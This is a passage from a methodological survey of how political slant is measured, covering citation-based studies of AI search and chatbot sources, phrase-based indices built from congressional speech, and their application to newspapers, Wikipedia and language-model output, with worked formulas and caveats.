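They also describe Grok 3 as the least neutral engine, because only 16% of its responses cited sources whose scores averaged exactly zero. This is an odd test of neutrality, since a response that cites one site at −8 and another at +8 passes, while one that cites only a site at −0.1 fails.

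*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) weighted sites by clicks instead of citations, using a commercial firm's estimates of how many visitors each AI platform sent to 8,082 news and media sites in 2025. In the formula above, *n*ⱼ becomes the number of visitors the platform sent to site *j*, and *s*ⱼ is still the site's MBFC score.

| Where the visitors came from, 2025 | Mean slant (−10 to +10) |
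|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.41 |
| Gemini | −0.42 |
| Ordinary search | −0.43 |
| Grok | −0.47 |
| ChatGPT | −0.48 |
| Claude | −0.72 |

All six means are close to the middle of a 20-point scale. Claude's stands out, but moving about 7% of its traffic from sites scored 0 to sites scored −4 would be enough to produce its whole distance from ordinary search. AI platforms and ordinary search differ more in how their visitors are spread across the scale. Centrist sites received between 53% and 66% of the visitors from AI platforms but only 31% of those from ordinary search, which has a similar average because its visits to sites on the left and right roughly balance out.

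These figures weight sites by clicks, so a site that a chatbot cites constantly but nobody opens does not affect them. Traffic from AI platforms was also concentrated on few sites. Perplexity's was as concentrated as if it had gone to 21 equally popular sites, compared with 175 for ordinary search. MBFC's rating of a single large outlet can therefore substantially affect Perplexity's score.

Aral and colleagues compared ordinary Google results with AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above them. They sent the same 11,372 real search queries in 2024 and 2025, eventually from 243 countries. The Overviews linked to fewer left-leaning sites and more centrist and right-leaning sites than the ordinary results did. However, MBFC rated only 18.7% of the references in the Overviews and 20.8% of the ordinary results. Aral and colleagues also counted sites in MBFC's "Pro-Science" category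 as centrist, so an Overview that linked to more medical sites would look more centrist even if its political sources stayed the same.

Aral and colleagues also found that Overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary results did. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found the opposite, using trending American queries from March and April 2026 and a credibility score that combines several sets of ratings. The score runs from 0 to 1, and sources averaged 0.73 in the Overviews and 0.65 in the ordinary results. The paper did not measure political leaning, but the disagreement between the two studies suggests that the choice of database, queries and dates can reverse a comparison of this kind.

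Together, these studies place the sources that AI search cites somewhat to the left of zero on the databases' scales. The sources that ordinary search returns are also left of zero, and it is unclear which group is further left.

In Iceland, one system's sources leaned the other way. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a service that used Google's Gemini models to search the web and answer questions. The University of Iceland was preparing it for a referendum on reopening talks to join the European Union. The researchers used a national survey to score news outlets. They subtracted the share of each outlet's audience on the left from the share on the right, then compared the result with the whole population. Across 287 answers, they could score 153 references, to nine outlets. The average score was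 +0.17, to the right of the Icelandic public.

### What the score mixes together

Several things happen before a citation appears. A user asks a question, the model turns it into search queries, a search index returns some pages, and the model picks which ones to cite. For any one question, the chance that a site is among the citations is

chance that the search returns it × chance that the model cites it once returned

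If the index returns eight left-leaning pages and two right-leaning ones, and the model chooses among them at random, about 80% of its citations will be left-leaning, even though its selection favors neither side.

Yang found that models from the same company cited very similar sets of news outlets, while models from different companies often had little in common. On a measure where 1 means that two models cited outlets in identical proportions, pairs from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. A company's models may share a search system as well as training, so either could explain the similarity. The sites cited in AI search can also differ from the ordinary results. In Xu and colleagues' data, 29.8% of the sites that Google's Overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same query.

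Small changes in the set-up can also change the score. The Icelandic researchers ran their questions again a few days later with the same model, the same search tool and a nearly identical prompt. The main difference was that the model now had to return its citations as a structured list. The score fell from +0.17 to −0.01. In the first run, the model never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. In the second, it cited RÚV 50 times with a list of trusted sites in the prompt and another 50 times without the list. The original score therefore applies to one configuration at one time and should not be treated as Gemini's overall slant.

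Publishers can partly control what chatbots cite by posting a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not visit. The major AI companies have promised to respect these files. By December 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues, 2,613 of the 8,082 sites had at some point blocked the crawlers that fetch pages for ChatGPT, and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity's. Far fewer had blocked Claude's (484) or Grok's (271). Outlets in the centre or just left of it made up 52% of all the sites, but 75% to 92% of those that blocked crawlers, depending on the platform.

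Such blocking can change a chatbot's score while the model stays the same. If three equally large sites score −3, 0 and +3, their average is zero, but if the first one blocks the crawler, the average of the other two is +1.5. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues recalculated the mean score each month for the sites still open to each platform. They weighted every site by its search traffic in 2022, so that neither the model's choices nor the users' could affect the result. The mean drifted to the right for ChatGPT and Perplexity and stayed roughly flat for Gemini.

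Claude kept access to most of the centrist and left-leaning publishers that blocked ChatGPT. This could be one reason Claude's traffic leaned further left, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because even fewer publishers blocked Grok, and Grok's score was close to that of ordinary search.

Blocking Perplexity cut a publisher's visitors from the platform by 46–48%. Zhou and colleagues estimated that when the share of blockers among sites of similar size rose by ten percentage points, a site's visitors from Perplexity rose by about 52%. The same rise among sites of similar slant added only about 4%. When a large centre-left newspaper blocks Perplexity, most of the gain therefore seems to go to other large publishers, largely regardless of their politics.

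Publishers can also affect the score by producing more pages. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a September 2026 audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites. NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. ChatGPT had the highest citation rate, at 70.8%, and Grok had the lowest, at 29.2%. If each chatbot gave 24 answers, ChatGPT cited these sites in only four more answers than Copilot and Perplexity, which tied for second.

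Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. But NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so a chatbot with no political preference might have produced the same three-to-one ratio. Testing this would require counting the relevant pages on each side. Because the prompts involved these particular sites, the audit also does not show how often those sites appear in answers to ordinary election questions.

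The sources a chatbot cites depend on more than the number of available pages. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports on websites of unknown origin that targeted important U.S. House races. ChatGPT used the sites in its responses, but Google's products did not promote them. The sites were on the public web, so the companies' own systems must account for at least part of the difference.

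A citation-weighted mean could miss such sites because a new site may not have a score yet. The Alaska Independent, one such partisan publication, registered its web address only in May 2026.

The political leaning of a user's question also affects which sources chatbots cite. Yang adjusted for the topic and wording of questions, found that the tilt remained, and concluded that it came mainly from the AI systems. But those systems include the model, the search index and whatever publishers allow them to read. None of these studies isolated the model's part, which a researcher could do by giving several models the same fixed set of pages and comparing which pages they cite.

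### How the answer uses a source

Groseclose and Milyo discarded citations that a speaker made only to criticise a group, but the studies of chatbots count every link. If a chatbot links to a conservative website to rebut it, the mean slant of its sources moves to the right.

A source-leaning score also gives every page on a website the same value. In the Icelandic study, expert reviewers marked several citations of Vísir, a mainstream news portal, as untrustworthy. All of these were opinion pieces by members of the public, not newsroom articles.

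An answer can link to a centrist news agency and still contain a claim that the agency never made. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to compare each with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 4.1% of all claims, the pages contradicted the claim or each other, and for 7.0%, the text that the researchers could retrieve did not address the claim. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. Answers with more credible sources were hardly better supported (the correlation was about 0.05).

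A count of links also doesn't measure how much each source contributed. One partisan article might supply an answer's whole argument while four links to news agencies confirm dates and names. The citation-weighted mean would give all five equal weight.

### Asking models to rate think tanks

In *AI Models Rate ‘Right’ Think Tanks Lower in Terms of Morality*, Pinto, Gailes and Chew (2025) also used think tanks, but they asked models for opinions about them. Five leading models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, rated 26 American think tanks on 12 criteria. The researchers are from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), which is itself a conservative think tank and so has a stake in the result. The centre-left groups in the study included Brookings, Third Way and New America, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy site.

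| Leaning of the think tanks | Average rating out of 5 (models of 2025) |
|---|---|
| Left | 3.4 |
| Centre-left | 3.9 |
| Centre-right | 3.4 |
| Right | 2.8 |

The gap between the centre-left and the right was widest for objectivity, where the averages were 3.4 and 1.8. For research quality they were 4.4 and 3.0, and for moral integrity 3.8 and 2.8.

Pinto and colleagues call this a "clear ideological tilt", but the models favoured moderate groups as well as the left. Moderate groups scored 0.5 or 0.6 points higher than the others on the same side, and left-leaning groups scored 0.5 or 0.6 points higher than equally moderate right-leaning groups. About half of the 1.1-point gap between the centre-left and the right therefore reflects a preference for the left, and the other half reflects a preference for the centre.

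Ratings from different companies' models were highly correlated. Pinto and colleagues conclude from this that the bias comes from how the models work rather than from web search or individual companies. But models trained on similar text would also agree if they were repeating the groups' reputations, fair or unfair. An outside measure of research quality would help show whether the lower ratings are undeserved, though the dispute between Nyhan and Groseclose over doctorates suggests that people would argue about the measure.

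A model's rating of a group doesn't show how often the model would cite it. A rating prompt names the group and requires a number, so even a think tank that the model would never mention gets a score. When a model writes about tax policy, it chooses from many possible sources. It might cite a group it rates poorly because the user wants both sides, or never cite a small institute it rates highly. The AEI study therefore cannot replace a count of citations, but it suggests that models left to choose their own sources may cite moderate groups more than legislators do, which a count could test.

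### What a full think-tank estimate would need

None of the studies described here applies Groseclose and Milyo's full method to text from a language model. Zhou and colleagues discuss both Groseclose and Milyo's work and recent audits of AI search, but mention no study that does this. The method could work on models, but it would need several changes.

A researcher could ask a model for several hundred briefings on policy questions, without naming any think tanks in the prompts, and count the groups it cites. It would be useful to do this with search off as well as on, because with search off the citations come from what the model learned in training, and the search index and crawler blocks cannot affect them directly. But the model may then attribute invented reports to real groups, so someone would have to check that each report exists and supports the claim. An invented Brookings report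 is still evidence that the model associates Brookings with the topic, so the researcher could calculate the score with and without the invented reports.

Groseclose and Milyo wanted at least 300 citations for each outlet. In the example with two groups, 300 independent citations gave a standard error of about 2.7 points on the ADA scale. A model's citations would not be independent, because repeated answers to one prompt tend to name the same groups. If each prompt yields *m* citations with a correlation of *ρ* between them, *n* citations contain only as much information as

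*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With 30 prompts, ten citations from each and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 citations are worth 81, and the standard error nearly doubles, to about 5 points. Doubling the number of answers to each prompt would only raise the 81 to 90. Writing more prompts would help much more.

Coders would then have to remove citations that criticise a group or give it an ideological label. A language model could do most of this screening, and a politically mixed team like Groseclose and Milyo's could check a sample of its decisions.

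The congressional side would also need new data, because the original counts end in 2002, before Third Way existed, and the legislators who cite a group now may differ from those who cited it then. A current estimate would require recent speeches from the Congressional Record and adjusted ADA scores for the same years. Even then, the comparison with Congress would be imperfect for a model without search, because its training text covers many years and its citations might resemble those of several Congresses.

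Kerr's objection that journalists and politicians cite sources for different reasons would also apply to chatbots. Developers may train a chatbot to present both sides, which would pull its score toward the middle, as a norm of balance does for journalists. The researcher could partly address this by scoring current newspaper articles with the same congressional estimates and comparing the chatbot's score with theirs, although errors peculiar to chatbots would remain. The researcher should also repeat the estimate with each major group left out in turn, since removing the National Taxpayers Union alone moved the original outlets' scores by nearly nine points.

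## Inferring slant from partisan phrases

A newspaper can print hundreds of political articles without naming a think tank, and those articles provide no data for a measure based on think-tank citations. Gentzkow and Shapiro instead counted phrases, which they selected using speeches in Congress. The average newspaper in their study used these phrases more than 13,000 times in 2005.

In 2005, Republicans and Democrats in Congress favored different names for the federal tax on inherited assets. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. That year the Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times used it only 1.3 times as often. Gentzkow and Shapiro extended this comparison to 1,000 phrases.

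### Choosing the phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro began with the 2005 Congressional Record. A script removed very common words and reduced the others to their stems, so that "war on terror", "war against terror" and "wars on terror" all became "war terror". It then counted every phrase of two or three words, by speaker and party. In the 2007 version of their paper, they explain that most single words appear in too many contexts to be informative, and that phrases of four or more words added little precision.

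The Record contains millions of different phrases, so they first removed those unlikely to help measure newspapers' slant. They kept a two-word phrase only if it appeared in between 200 and 15,000 newspaper headlines from 2000 to 2005, and three-word phrases faced a similar test. These limits removed procedural formulas such as "yield the remainder of my time", which the majority party says more often, and everyday expressions such as "third quarter".

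They ranked the remaining phrases by Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the two parties' counts depart from what one would expect if both used the phrase equally often. Let *R* and *D* be the number of times that Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, *R*′ and *D*′ the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length, and *N* the sum of the four counts. Then

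χ² = *N*(*RD*′ − *DR*′)² / [(*R* + *D*)(*R* + *R*′)(*D* + *D*′)(*R*′ + *D*′)]

The paper's printed formula omits *N*, which does not affect the ranking because *N* is the same for all phrases of a given length.

Suppose Republicans use a phrase 120 times in 100,000 and Democrats use it 30 times in 100,000. Then *R*′ is 99,880, *D*′ is 99,970 and *N* is 200,000, and the formula gives a chi-squared of about 54. If both parties used the phrase equally often, each would have used it 75 times. Both counts differ from 75 by 45, so a rough calculation by hand gives 45²/75 + 45²/75 = 54.

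A simple ratio of the two counts would favour rare phrases. If Republicans used a phrase three times and Democrats never did, the ratio would be infinite, even though three uses would all come from the same party by chance a quarter of the time. The phrase's chi-squared, by contrast, is only about 3.

Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 two-word phrases and the 500 three-word phrases with the highest values. These are some of them:

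| Used more by Democrats | Used more by Republicans |
|---|---|
| estate tax | death tax |
| private accounts | personal accounts |
| tax breaks | tax relief |
| war in Iraq | war on terror |
| minimum wage | illegal aliens |
| Rosa Parks | Grand Ole Opry |

Some of these phrases are rival names for the same thing. In 2005, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised candidates to say "personal accounts", never "private accounts", when describing President Bush's plan for Social Security, the state pension system. Other phrases mostly reflect what each party chose to talk about. The index therefore combines word choice with topic choice, and some of the topics have little to do with politics outside Congress. A Nashville newspaper of any political slant would presumably mention the Grand Ole Opry, the city's country music show.

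### From phrases to a score

The next step relates each phrase to the politics of the members who use it. Let *y*ᵢ be the share of the 2004 two-party presidential vote that went to George W. Bush in the constituency of member *i*. (This is closely related to the adjusted ADA scores that Groseclose and Milyo used, with a correlation of about 0.75 in size.) Let *f*ₚᵢ be phrase *p*'s share of all the times that member *i* used any of the 1,000 phrases. For each phrase, Gentzkow and Shapiro fitted a straight line across all members:

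*f*ₚᵢ = *a*ₚ + *b*ₚ*y*ᵢ + error

The intercept *a*ₚ is the predicted share for a member whose constituency gave Bush no votes. The slope *b*ₚ is positive if members from more Republican places use the phrase more, and negative if they use it less.

For a newspaper *n*, the shares *f*ₚₙ are known and the politics are not. Its score is the value of *y* at which the lines come closest to the newspaper's shares:

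*ŷ*ₙ = Σₚ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚₙ − *a*ₚ) / Σₚ *b*ₚ²

Any one phrase implies a score of (*f*ₚₙ − *a*ₚ)/*b*ₚ, and the formula is a weighted average of these, with weights *b*ₚ². Phrases whose use varies steeply with politics therefore count the most. Here is an invented example with a list of only three phrases:

| Phrase | Intercept *a* | Slope *b* | Newspaper's share | Score implied by this phrase | Weight *b*² |
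|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| death tax | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| estate tax | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| tax code | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

*ŷ* = (0.16 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.20) / 0.42 = 0.41

The newspaper uses these phrases like a member of Congress from a state or district where Bush won 41% of the vote. "Tax code" on its own implies a much lower score, but it hardly affects the result because its slope is shallow.

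The method counts phrases without regard to context. Suppose these shares came from 100 uses, and the newspaper then printed 20 more mentions of "death tax", all in quotations from people ridiculing the term. Its score would rise from 0.41 to 0.60. Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to exclude opinion pieces but not quotations. When they checked their search results for seven phrases, about 10% of the uses were in quotations and 22% were in articles that were clearly or possibly opinion. "Death tax" was the worst case, with 36% and 51% respectively.

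A single phrase can also dominate a newspaper's score. They dropped the Chicago Defender, a historically Black newspaper, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. The main cause was its use of the phrase "African American", which is strongly associated with liberal members of Congress.

To see how noisy the scores were, Gentzkow and Shapiro used the same formula to score members of Congress, whose constituencies' votes they knew. These scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the votes. Squaring this gives 0.37, so politics accounted for 37% of the variation in the scores and noise for the other 63%. Gentzkow and Shapiro suggest assuming a similar share of noise for newspapers.

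### What slant follows

Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 newspapers, which together had 74% of American daily circulation. Four of them, including USA Today, had no clear home market. For the other 429, they compared slant with the local vote. Where Bush's vote share was ten points higher, the newspaper's score was about 1.5 points higher, which is more than a third of a standard deviation.

Within a state, readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant. The owner's identity explained 4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Newspapers with the same owner had somewhat similar scores, with a correlation of 0.29, but owners tend to have papers in places that are close together and politically similar. The correlation fell to 0.09 once Gentzkow and Shapiro adjusted for the state and the local vote. Political donations by newspaper companies and their executives did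 not predict slant either.

Readers' politics might explain only 22% of the variation in scores because so much of that variation is noise. In the whole sample, it explained about 19%. If only 37% of the variation is real, that 19% is about half of the real variation.

Newspapers could also be shaping their readers' politics. To test this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which predicts how a place votes but is unlikely to depend on a newspaper's slant. When they used only the differences in voting that church attendance predicts, the relationship between voting and slant was about as strong as before.

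They also measured demand directly. Within a city, right-leaning newspapers sold relatively better in the more Republican postal districts, and left-leaning ones in the more Democratic districts. They used these sales to calculate the most profitable slant for each newspaper. The average was 46.0, close to the newspapers' actual average of 47.3.

Gentzkow and Shapiro write that the index can compare newspapers with one another but not with a benchmark of "true" or "unbiased" reporting. They go further in the 2007 version, saying that calling one newspaper "less biased" than another "has no meaning" in their framework. They also report in that version that the average newspaper's language resembled that of a left-of-centre member of Congress, as Groseclose and Milyo had found, but that the most profitable slant was also left of centre. Whether the average newspaper is slanted therefore depends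 on whether one compares it with Congress or with its market.

### Partisan differences that arise by chance

Most phrases are rare, so many differences in who uses them are due to chance. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) showed that simple measures can count these chance differences as partisanship.

They wanted to know how differently the two parties have spoken since 1873, and defined the difference by how well a listener could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. Let *r*ₚ and *d*ₚ be the probabilities that a Republican and a Democrat choose phrase *p*. A listener who starts with no idea of the party and hears *p* should put the chance that the speaker is a Republican at

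ρₚ = *r*ₚ / (*r*ₚ + *d*ₚ)

Partisanship is the probability that the listener assigns, on average, to the speaker's true party:

π = ½ Σₚ *r*ₚρₚ + ½ Σₚ *d*ₚ(1 − ρₚ)

It is 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common.

The simplest estimate of π, which replaces the probabilities with the observed frequencies, can be far too high. Suppose both parties draw at random from the same million phrases, all equally likely, and each party speaks 1,000 phrases. The true value of π is 0.5. But on average the parties will have only one phrase in common, so nearly every phrase spoken will seem exclusive to one party, and the estimate will be close to 1.

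The simple estimate is also too high on real speeches. Gentzkow and colleagues had 508,352 phrases from 7,732 speakers. When they assigned party labels to the speakers at random, the true value was 0.5 by construction, but the simple estimate was far higher. The error also varied with how much members spoke in each period. This created false trends, and the simple estimate made language look much more partisan in the distant past. Restricting the vocabulary to the most common 1% of phrases did not eliminate the error.

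The error arises because each accident counts twice. If a Republican happens to use an unusual phrase, this raises both the phrase's frequency among Republicans and the estimate of how Republican the phrase is. The leave-out estimator breaks this link by judging each speaker's phrases only from what other people said:

π̂ = ½ × (average over Republicans of Σₚ *f*ₚᵢρₚ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾) + ½ × (average over Democrats of Σₚ *f*ₚᵢ(1 − ρₚ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾))

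Here *f*ₚᵢ is phrase *p*'s share of speaker *i*'s phrases, and ρₚ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the estimate of ρₚ from all speakers except *i*. The calculation excludes phrases used by only one speaker. With random party labels, the calculation gave values close to 0.5, as it should. But it cannot adjust for other differences between speakers, such as region, and it does not produce a list of the most partisan phrases.

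For those purposes, Gentzkow and colleagues built a penalised estimator. It assumes that phrases are equally popular in both parties unless there is enough evidence against this. Leaving out the adjustments for region and other characteristics, it chooses αₚ and φₚ for each phrase to minimise

Σᵢ [*m*ᵢ exp(αₚ + φₚ*R*ᵢ) − *c*ₚᵢ(αₚ + φₚ*R*ᵢ)] + λₚ|φₚ|

In this formula, *c*ₚᵢ is the number of times speaker *i* used the phrase, *m*ᵢ is the speaker's total number of phrases, and *R*ᵢ is 1 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats. The phrase's general popularity is αₚ, and φₚ is the effect of being a Republican. The sum is smaller when the model fits the counts better. The last term is the penalty, which grows with the size of the party effect.

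The formula makes φₚ exactly zero unless the number of Republican uses differs by more than λₚ from what equal popularity would predict. Suppose λₚ is 10. For the phrase with 120 Republican and 30 Democratic uses, equal popularity predicts 75 Republican uses. The actual number is 45 higher, so the phrase keeps a party effect, but the penalty shrinks the estimated ratio from 4:1 to 2.75:1. For the phrase with three Republican uses and no Democratic ones, the difference is only 1.5, so the estimator treats it as neutral. Gentzkow and colleagues chose the penalties with a statistical criterion that weighs fit against the number of party effects in the model.

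With this correction, the history looks very different. A listener who heard one minute of speech, or about 33 phrases, would on average have assigned the speaker's true party a probability of 54% in 1873–75 and 57% in 1989–90. By 2007–09, that probability had risen to 73%. The increase began with the 1994 election, when Republicans won Congress on a platform that consultants had helped to word. Most of the increase came from the parties using different words for the same topics rather than choosing different topics.

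The newspaper index of 2010 is less vulnerable to this problem, because chance patterns in congressional speech are unrelated to what newspapers print. A phrase that looks partisan by chance adds noise to the newspapers' scores without systematically moving them apart. However, the correlation of 0.61 probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated it from the same speeches they had used to pick the phrases and fit the lines. Noise may therefore account for even more than 63% of the variation between newspapers.

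### Using the phrases on other texts

Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, applied Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrases and estimates to about 28,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics. The early articles leaned Democratic on average. This lean shrank over the encyclopedia's first decade, mainly because people added new articles that leaned the other way. Most articles kept roughly their original slant as they were revised.

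A difference in average slant could reflect a difference in topics. Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, controlled for this by matching 3,918 Wikipedia articles to Encyclopædia Britannica articles on the same subjects, all collected on the same day. The Wikipedia articles leaned more towards the Democrats. They were also more biased, which Greenstein and Zhu define as having a slant score further from zero in either direction. Wikipedia articles with many revisions differed less from their Britannica counterparts. Wikipedia's articles were longer, and per word the two encyclopedias had almost the same bias.

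Matching is a good way to hold the topic constant, but the measure of bias treats a score of zero as unbiased, and Gentzkow and Shapiro did not design their index for that use. The measure also turns noise into bias, because taking absolute values stops random errors from cancelling out. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, articles whose true scores are all zero will have an average measured bias of about 0.8σ.

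Phrase lists also go out of date. In the estimates by Gentzkow and colleagues, "minimum wage" was among the most Republican phrases of 1987–88, but by 2005 it was a Democratic one. "American people" leaned Democratic in 2007–08 and Republican in 2015–16. A newspaper that never changed its wording could therefore move from one side of the scale to the other as Congress changed, so new text should be scored against a recent Congress.

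*Media Slant is Contagious* (Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues, 2020) uses the penalised method to fit a separate model for each period. The vocabulary is 14,224 two-word phrases that appeared in both congressional speeches and newspapers. An article's score is the sum of the party effects φₚ of its phrases, weighted by how often each appears, and a newspaper's slant is the share of its articles that score above zero.

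Widmer and colleagues applied this method to the opening words of 15.1 million articles from 718 local newspapers, published between 2005 and 2008, to find out whether Fox News had influenced the local press. Places where many people watch Fox may already have conservative newspapers, so they used Fox's channel number in the local cable line-up to isolate its effect. People watch channels with low numbers more, and the numbers are largely a historical accident. Where channel position made Fox's audience one standard deviation larger, local newspapers were about half a standard deviation further to the right. Coverage of local matters such as schools and hospitals also shifted, which suggests that newspapers were not just copying stories from Fox.

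Their results also show how hard it is to infer slant from one short text. The model classified 71% of Republican speeches as Republican, but also 42% of Democratic speeches, even though it had been trained on these speeches. The shares were 48% for Fox News and 34% for MSNBC, a more liberal channel. Averages over thousands of articles can be informative even when the score of any one article is not, and a single answer from a chatbot calls for the same caution as a single article.

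### Measuring slant without speeches from Congress

A researcher can also look for the main differences among newspapers and ask afterwards whether they are political. D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-Learning media bias*, did this with articles from about 100 outlets, one topic at a time. They deleted direct quotations, so that only the journalists' own words counted. They then modelled the expected number of times that phrase *p* appears in newspaper *n*, usually as

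exp(Σₖ *w*ₖ*U*ₚₖ*V*ₙₖ)

Each *k* is a dimension along which newspapers differ. Its overall strength is *w*ₖ, the phrase's position on it is *U*ₚₖ, and the newspaper's position is *V*ₙₖ. The first dimension mainly reflects how common each phrase is and how large each newspaper is. The next two describe differences in wording.

For articles on the Black Lives Matter protests, one dimension separated newspapers that outside raters had placed on the left from those on the right. The conservative site PJ Media used "riots" about once per article, while the New York Times used it about once in 50 articles. Newspapers' positions on this topic correlated at 0.90 with their positions on abortion. For military spending, the main division was between outlets that tend to accept the claims of governments and large companies and those that challenge them. The left-leaning CNN and the right-leaning Fox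 News were close together. A scale built from the two parties in Congress would not capture this second division.

The method still involves human judgement. D'Alonzo and Tegmark screened the 1,000 most informative phrases on each topic by hand, and they needed outside ratings to identify which dimension ran from left to right. They also set the average newspaper in their sample to zero, so adding conservative outlets would shift every other newspaper's score to the left.

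Because the method ignored context, it made some mistakes. It placed Jacobin, a socialist magazine, on the right because Jacobin often writes approvingly about "socialism" and conservative outlets often use the word to attack the idea. Similarly, PJ Media used "defund the police" about 11 times as often per article as the New York Times did, mostly to mock it. D'Alonzo and Tegmark call this problem "nutpicking", or showcasing an opponent's most extreme statements.

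A trained classifier can take context into account. In their October 2026 study of journalists who change employer, Boxell and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model that represents each word using the words on both sides of it, to predict whether a Democratic or a Republican politician had shared a given news article on Twitter. Their reference texts are news articles, which resemble newspaper writing more than speeches in Congress do. On articles held back from training, the classifier's accuracy averaged 82% across the two parties, and it matched human readers' judgements better than a phrase-based classifier did.

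With these scores, Boxell and colleagues found that journalists who changed newspapers closed about 77% of the gap in slant between the old paper and the new one. Journalists explained an estimated 14% of the variation in average slant between newspapers, slightly less than the share Gentzkow and Shapiro attributed to readers. Boxell and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap may not be purely political, because a reporter may also take sources, specialist subjects and writing habits to a new job.

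A classifier also has a baseline, which depends on its training data. Democrats had shared 70% of the articles, so without a correction, the classifier would have given an article equally typical of both parties about a 30% chance of being Republican. Boxell and colleagues gave the two parties equal total weight in each month, which raises that chance to about 50%.

A classifier is also harder to inspect than a list of phrases. It might identify a newspaper by its style and predict the party that tends to share that newspaper. To check, Boxell and colleagues trained versions of the classifier on some outlets and tested them on others. Accuracy averaged 77%, compared with 83% when the same outlets appeared in both sets, although the difference could be due to chance. Most of what the classifier learned therefore applied to outlets outside its training data, but all of the outlets published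 news for human readers in the same decade.

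## Partisan phrases in text written by language models

In January 2025, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published David Rozado's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, which compares the phrases in language models' text with those in congressional speeches. Rozado believed it was the first study to apply this method to AI systems. It covers six base models, 20 chat models (including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which their developers deliberately slanted with further training on one-sided text. Newer models have since replaced the chat models.

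### The phrases and the prompts

Rozado took remarks from the Congressional Record for 2010 to 2022, removed very common words and congressional terms such as "chairman", and counted the remaining two-word phrases. He ranked them by the chi-squared statistic that Gentzkow and Shapiro used.

To remove phrases that people rarely use outside Congress, he sampled 5,000 New York Times articles from each year, 65,000 in all, and dropped any phrase that was not among the 200,000 most common in them. He also dropped the 100 most common phrases, which were often generic, such as "New York". He then kept the 1,000 most partisan remaining phrases for each party. The Democratic list includes "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights", and the Republican list includes "southern border", "job creators" and "government spending".

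Gentzkow and Shapiro filtered their phrases with headlines from many newspapers. A filter that uses only the New York Times could remove phrases that conservative papers print often and the Times rarely does. The cut-off is low, though, so the filter probably removed few such phrases.

Each model then answered 30 prompts on each of 27 policy topics. One prompt asked the model to discuss "ways in which the U.S. could refine its policies concerning" immigration. Each model also answered 15 prompts about each of 290 public figures, including senators, governors, Supreme Court justices, journalists and foreign leaders. Rozado varied the temperature at random between 0 and 1.

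Each model wrote 810 policy answers and 4,350 texts about people, so 84% of the texts are about people. A text about a senator may contain partisan phrases only because it describes what the senator has campaigned for, so the choice of public figures could affect the scores considerably.

### Measuring the distance from each party

The score uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of proportions differ. Let *p*ᵢ be phrase *i*'s share of all the partisan phrases in a model's text, *q*ᵢ its share in one party's speeches, and *m*ᵢ the average of the two. Then

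JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two texts have no phrases in common. A phrase with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum in which its share appears. Rozado's score is

JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means that the model's text is closer to the Democrats' speeches. Here is an invented example with three phrases:

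| Phrase | Share in Democrats' speeches | Share in Republicans' speeches | Share in the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| gun violence | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| minimum wage | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| southern border | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

For "gun violence", the average of the model's share and the Democrats' share is 0.45. The phrase therefore adds ½ × 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.45) + ½ × 0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.45), or about 0.004, to the divergence from the Democrats. "Minimum wage" adds nothing because its two shares are equal, and "southern border" adds about 0.012, for a total of 0.016. The same calculation for the Republicans gives 0.125, so the score is 0.016 − 0.125, or about −0.11.

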